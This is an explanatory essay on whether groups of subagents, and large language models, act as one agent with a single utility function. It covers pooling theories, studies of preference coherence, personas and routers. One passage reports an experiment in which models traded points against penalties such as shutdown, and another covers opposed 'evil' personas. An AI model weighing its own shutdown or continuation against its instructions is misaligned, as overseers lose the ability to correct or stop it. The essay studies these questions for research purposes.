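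One critic compares a successful coalition to the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms with specialized jobs that most people mistake for a single jellyfish. The critic thinks natural selection or training turns the members of a tight coalition into parts of one machine, and that members who keep bargaining may pick a leader at random and so become an ordinary maximizer. Ngo objects that a random leader is far from Pareto-optimal. Ngo is right for the appetites in Critch and Russell's example, where a coin toss for the whole cake is worth 15 to each agent and an even split is worth 20. If both agents value cake linearly, though, the toss is as good as the split.

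Ngo concedes that the theory needs much more mathematical structure. It doesn't yet predict which procedure a given set of subagents would agree on, so no behavior could be evidence against it.

### One theory for parts and wholes

*Hierarchical Agency*, which the researcher Jan Kulveit wrote as a conversation with the AI model Claude, describes what the missing mathematics should look like. It considers agents that contain other agents, such as a company and its departments. Kulveit borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a group is an agent if assuming that it has beliefs and goals helps to predict its behavior. An ant colony probably passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping mall doesn't.

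Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole is the same type of mathematical object as its parts. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract wouldn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also represent beliefs and goals. It should cover cases such as a company that tries to make its employees more loyal, or a whole that gains power at its parts' expense. Kulveit hopes it could also define what it means for a person to treat their conflicting desires kindly instead of suppressing them.

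Harsanyi's theorem meets the first demand because two expected-utility maximizers merge into a third, which can merge again. Critch and Russell's theorem also meets it if we describe the merged agent as unsure which member's world it is in. But in both cases the members play no further part once the merged agent exists, so neither theory can describe a conflict between the whole and its parts. Ngo's coalitions keep their members, but the procedure that joins them has no beliefs or goals of its own unless we interpret the market's prices as beliefs and the results of the vote as goals.

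A reader of Kulveit's essay proposed a small model of when several agents count as one. In this model, a decision shows a goal if it is the only best decision for some beliefs and some utility function. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each may have a goal. For instance, one could be trying to match the other's choice while believing that the other would foresee a definite choice and do the opposite. As a pair they have no goal, because their two tosses produce an average of four results, and an average can't be better than all of them. If both choose heads, the pair does have a goal. By the same test, Alice and Bob have a common goal if they always cut the cake in half, but not if they always toss for it. However, the test assumes the independence axiom. Under Garrabrant's rule, a pair with one cake that nobody can cut has a definite goal that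 only the toss achieves.

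## A language model as a pool of subagents

Kulveit asked for a theory in which an agent is the same type of mathematical object as its parts. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) have since developed one for neural networks in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which treats both the network and each of its subagents as a probability distribution over outcomes.

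The main example is the large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities.

In the theory, a subagent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the subagent gives it. If outcomes really occur with probabilities P(o), subagent i can expect a welfare of

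W_i(P) = Σ P(o) · log P_i(o),

where P_i(o) is its own probability for outcome o. Logarithms of probabilities are never above zero, so the best possible welfare is 0. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because training rewards a language model for the logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next.

### Drawing lots or compromising

Suppose a restaurant's chatbot has to recommend steak, tofu or soup. One subagent likes steak but not tofu, another likes tofu but not steak, and both like soup best. There are two standard ways to pool their distributions, using weights β that add up to 1:

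- Linear pooling averages the probabilities: P(o) = Σ β_i · P_i(o).
- Logarithmic pooling multiplies them: P(o) = (1/Z) · Π P_i(o)^β_i, where Z makes the results add up to 1.

With equal weights, logarithmic pooling multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales. Before rescaling, this gives √(0.299 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0173 for both steak and tofu, and 0.7 for soup. Dividing each by their total of about 0.735 gives the last row of the table.

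| Who decides | Steak | Tofu | Soup | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak subagent alone | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.700 | −0.62 for itself |
| Tofu subagent alone | 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.700 | −0.62 for itself |
| Linear pool | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.700 | −1.47 for each |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.0235 | 0.0235 | 0.953 | −0.53 for each |

Linear pooling amounts to tossing a coin for who decides. The steak subagent's expected welfare is −0.62 if it wins the toss and −2.32 if the tofu subagent wins, because the result may then be tofu, to which the steak subagent assigns almost no probability. The average is −1.47, so the coin toss leaves each subagent worse off than if it decided alone.

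Under logarithmic pooling nobody takes a turn, because both subagents influence every decision. Each nearly vetoes the dish that only the other likes, which leaves soup, and both do better than they would alone. (A subagent that gave tofu a probability of exactly zero would veto it completely.)

Adding networks' scores also produces logarithmic pooling. In its last step, a language model computes a score for each token and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so adding two networks' scores multiplies their probabilities. The pool's score is a weighted sum of its members' log probabilities, which is the same form as the utility function in Harsanyi's theorem.

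### When can everybody gain?

Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off. This is because when outcomes come from the tofu subagent's distribution, no other distribution gives them a higher average log probability. The steak subagent can therefore gain from the tofu subagent's turns only if the tofu subagent does better alone than the steak subagent does. So the subagent that does best alone can't gain from any other subagent's turns.

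Logarithmic pooling doesn't benefit every subagent if there are only two outcomes. Suppose the restaurant has run out of soup, leaving steak and tofu, and two subagents give steak probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The pool's probability lies between the two. This suits the subagent that gave 0.6, since it also prefers steak to tofu, but the subagent that gave 0.9 is less likely to get steak. If the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.9, both would lose.

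With three or more outcomes, any number of subagents can all gain, but only if their distributions are compatible. For example, suppose a steak fanatic assigns a probability of 0.98 to steak and 0.01 to each of the other outcomes, while a tofu fanatic assigns 0.98 to tofu. Each gains only if the pool gives their favorite food a probability above 0.98, and no weights can do that for both. Lee and colleagues prove that such incompatible sets exist for any number of subagents.

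A subagent's gain from joining a pool P can be written as

gain = H(P_i) − H(P) − KL(P‖P_i),

where H measures how uncertain a distribution is, and KL, which is never negative, measures how far the pool departs from the subagent's own distribution. For the steak subagent this is 0.62 − 0.22 − 0.31 = 0.09. A subagent therefore gains only if the pool is more certain than it is, by enough to make up for the departure.

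### Too many ways to divide a model

Suppose a chatbot recommends steak half the time, and tofu and soup a quarter of the time each. These probabilities don't determine which subagents it contains. It could be the equal-weight logarithmic pool of (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) and (0.333, 0.333, 0.333), or of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.571, 0.143, 0.286). Other pairs can be made by multiplying the chatbot's three probabilities by any three positive numbers to get one subagent, dividing them by the same numbers to get the other, and rescaling each set to add up to 1. This works because the numbers cancel when the two subagents are pooled.

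Lee and colleagues prove this in general. If no outcome has a probability of zero, any distribution can be factored into any number of subagents, all different from one another and from the whole. Some of them can be chosen in advance. For example, one can write down distributions for a pirate, a poet and a tax lawyer, add two or more suitable others, and reproduce a language model's behavior exactly. As with the chess program that anyone could divide on paper, reproducing the behavior with a set of subagents is no evidence that those subagents exist.

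Requiring every subagent to gain from the pool rules out some of these sets. For example, slightly altered copies of the whole can't all gain. But if one set meets the requirement, infinitely many do, because we can adjust two of its subagents slightly in opposite directions without changing the pool, and every subagent will still gain.

Nor does a gain for a subagent have to reach its own parts. Take the steak subagent, which gained by pooling with the tofu subagent, and split it into a part that wants steak and a part that wants soup:

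| | Steak | Tofu | Soup | Welfare alone | Welfare in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak subagent | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.700 | −0.62 | −0.53 |
| Its steak-loving part | 0.808 | 0.003 | 0.189 | −0.50 | −1.73 |
| Its soup-loving part | 0.041 | 0.0001 | 0.959 | −0.17 | −0.32 |

Pooling the two parts gives exactly the steak subagent, and dividing it doesn't change what the chatbot recommends. Yet both parts lose when the steak subagent gains. Similarly, a company can profit from a merger that is bad for its departments.

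Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to opposed personas. Suppose training gives a benevolent component more weight, while the model as a whole hardly changes and no like-minded component loses weight. They prove that some component opposed to the benevolent one must then gain weight too. Deliberately bringing out the opposed component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the benevolent one alone. They warn that these components are parts of a probability model and need not correspond to any persona or mechanism inside a real network.

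### Is predicting the same as wanting?

The theory depends on treating a subagent's probabilities as its preferences. Lee and colleagues take this from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents predict the outcomes they are going to bring about. Someone who likes cats expects to pet one. This is plausible for things an agent controls, since a person who has decided to have soup can predict that they will have it. But a weather forecaster who gives rain a 90 percent chance isn't hoping for rain. Similarly, a language model trained on thrillers learns to give high probabilities to a murderer's next words, which doesn't show that the model, or any part of it, favors murder.

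Expected utility theory separates probabilities from utilities because the same choice can come from different combinations of the two, so an observer can't work out a model's preferences from its choices without also knowing its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, make this point about medical decisions. If a model diagnoses a disease it considers 30 percent likely, it must be treating a missed case as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it considers the disease 60 percent likely, the same diagnosis fits a model that finds both mistakes equally bad.

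Oddly, the welfare measure also implies that the steak subagent would do best by its own standard if the chatbot always recommended soup. Its welfare would then be log 0.7 = −0.36, which is higher than the −0.53 it gets from the pool. It could have had this without a partner, but the theory requires it to draw outcomes according to its own probabilities even when it is alone. Part of the apparent benefit of compromise therefore comes from being less random.

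Neither the subagents nor the pool maximizes expected utility, because they draw outcomes at random and so sometimes choose ones with lower utility. Users can often set a language model to always give its most probable answer. A pool with that setting would maximize the weighted sum of its members' log probabilities in any single choice.

Ngo may think a subagent has to be more than a probability distribution. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, published online, reports his suggestion that a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness. This means roughly that the part responds strategically to its place in the wider world, which a fixed list of three probabilities doesn't do.

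### Do language models have one utility function?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by having a language model choose between options and checking whether its choices are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) listed 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer, and repeated the questions with the outcomes in reverse order. Then they looked for utilities that would explain the answers, allowing for some random variation.

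The largest models showed circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected if each choice were a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

This looks like strong evidence for a single utility function, though not an entirely consistent one. For instance, GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, the pattern that makes people abandon their plans as a reward gets close.

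In the study's most striking result, GPT-4o seemed to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had the same model compare lives in 11 countries on a rating scale. GPT-4o favored some countries over others when the scale had four points and no middle, but when a neutral point was added, it chose that point for every pair of countries.

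Forced choices are a standard method in economics, and they work if the subject is merely indifferent, because it will pick each option about equally often and the measured utilities will be equal. GPT-4o instead favored particular options when it had to choose and declared a tie when it could. A person might do the same if they sincerely believed that all lives count equally but had a bias they would disown. Which answer better predicts the model's behavior depends on whether its actual work lets it stay neutral.

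*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports a more demanding test. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had an AI model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. They then compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model has one utility function, moving up the ladder should never make the model less likely to choose the ladder's statement over any given one of the other statements.

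On average, the 16 model configurations passed this test for only 59.5 percent of the combinations of ladder and rival. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, passed 80.1 percent. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time. A model might therefore have circular preferences, choosing step 5 over step 4, step 4 over some rival, and that rival over step 5.

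The test is strict because one small dip anywhere among the seven steps counts as a failure. The choices mostly did rise along the ladder, and some of the dips may be noise. But the models usually chose decisively, and their failures were concentrated in certain subjects, which noise alone wouldn't be expected to cause. With reasoning switched on, the models passed 89 percent of the time on life and species but only 39 percent on personal freedom.

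Does consistency improve as models become more capable? Mazeika and colleagues found that it does, but Ajayi and colleagues didn't. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, support Mazeika's side with choices that had consequences. Each of 20 models chose between two questions and then had to answer the one it picked. More capable models had fewer circles, with a correlation of −0.67. But some of the weaker models had a strong habit of picking whichever option came first (or second), which produces circles that reveal little about what they want. Without those models, the correlation was still −0.60, but the trend was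 no longer significant when the researchers compared only the models' ranks. In a similar experiment with work tasks from different industries, leaving out such models made the trend statistically insignificant by either measure.

These findings are compatible if capable models rank very different things consistently but become inconsistent when the differences are small. The ladder test uses small steps, while the questions in Wang's study ranged from troubleshooting to relationship advice. The strongest models now in use are more capable than any these researchers tested, so it is still unclear how consistent they are.

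Models can be just as inconsistent when they estimate somebody else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two of these prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The models' answers didn't satisfy this equality, and no single utility function could reproduce them.

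### Preferences that don't motivate

An agent with a utility function should also act on it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models do. The models first chose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. Utilities inferred from these choices predicted 94.4 percent of the choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low.

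Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. A direct appeal to make an effort produced the better entry in 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models could have tried harder. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no sponsor. The models therefore ranked outcomes consistently and could vary their effort, but the ranking didn't affect how hard they tried.

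*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested for trade-offs involving the models themselves. Eight models played a game in which they could choose 1, 2 or 3 points, with instructions to get as many as possible. Choosing 3 would bring a penalty, such as a shutdown or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned free time. An agent that cares about both points and penalties should take the 3 points when the penalty is mild and give them up when it is severe.

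In 26 of 48 combinations of model and consequence, the researchers found no trade-off, and only about one in ten showed what they considered a coherent pattern. These results are weaker evidence against a utility function than they seem, because a model that always takes the 3 points could be maximizing one that counts only points, in line with its instructions. The evidence against a utility function comes from the cases in which a model's choices changed erratically as the penalty grew.

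### Personas, expert sub-networks and routers

If a language model has subagents, the most obvious candidates are personas, which are patterns of behavior such as a helpful assistant or a villain. A model learns many of them from human writing. Later training makes the assistant the default, but a prompt can bring out another persona. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes a persona from the prompt that elicits it. A developer can forbid the prompt without removing the persona.

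Changing a model's persona can change more than the style of its answers. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), Ji, Lee and colleagues gave eight models the same tasks with and without a persona. The persona made the answers deeper and more expert, but the models followed strict instructions correctly 17 to 30 percentage points less often. A persona can also change how a model describes itself. In one example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a model playing an engineer said that it was both a language model and an engineer. When the researchers altered its internal activity to push it away from the assistant persona, it denied being a language model.

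Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether personas have preferences of their own in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two models choose between tasks and worked out a utility for each task. They then repeated this in Gemma-3-27B with prompts for other personas. The utilities of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, which means the evil persona tended slightly to prefer tasks the assistant liked less, and no single utility function over tasks can describe both.

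But the personas shared some machinery. The researchers trained a simple formula to estimate, from the network's internal activity, how much the assistant valued a task. When they applied it unchanged to the evil persona, its estimates correlated weakly but positively (+0.243) with that persona's utilities. They also used the formula to control choices by adjusting the network's activity while it read two tasks. This raised the probability that it would choose a particular one from about 5 to about 95 percent, on average across six personas.

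This suggests that a persona is closer to a setting of one program than to a separate program. The network seems to partly reuse the same internal signal for "good" across personas, and the persona affects which tasks activate it. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a common set of preferences underlying all the personas, which one might expect if a single agent were playing every role, and found no clear sign of one.

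In this case, whoever writes the prompt is largely the arbiter. That need not make the model irrational, since a utility function can depend on an agent's state, as it did for the hungry person choosing between a meal and a book. But small changes to a prompt can change what a model prefers even when nobody asks for a new persona. Khan and colleagues had models compare cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They chose roles that shouldn't lead to different judgments, but the models' preferences shifted anyway.

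Yamin and colleagues found something similar with four models making diagnoses. They asked each model for the probability of a disease and for a decision, then worked out which penalties for mistakes would best explain its decisions. Those penalties explained between 61 and 82 percent of the decisions. When the prompt also stated a probability of disease, the figure rose to at least 85 percent, even if that probability was the model's own earlier estimate. But the models also began to act as if passing the decision to someone else carried a larger penalty, although a reminder of its own estimate gives a model no reason to change its penalties.

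Many large models have layers made up of several sub-networks called experts, and a small gating network picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them at a time. Its developers found no obvious division of labor by topic, despite the name. Experts are real parts of the network, unlike the subagents in a factored distribution, and they take turns. But a turn lasts for only one token in one layer, the same training objective shapes all the experts, and nobody has shown that they have preferences. The network also adds up their outputs in the middle of the calculation, and later layers transform the sum before any probabilities exist, so the experts are not pooled logarithmically.

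A router passes a whole query to one of several complete models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. Of the three arrangements, routing comes closest to programs taking turns in control. A router can make a service inconsistent even if each model is consistent. Suppose the fast model prefers morning flights, the slow one prefers evening flights, and the router sends short requests to the fast model. A travel agent built on this service might book a morning flight, pay to change it after a longer message, and pay again to change it back after a shorter one. As with options that serve one reward, this wouldn't happen if both models judged flights by the same measure and made no mistakes.
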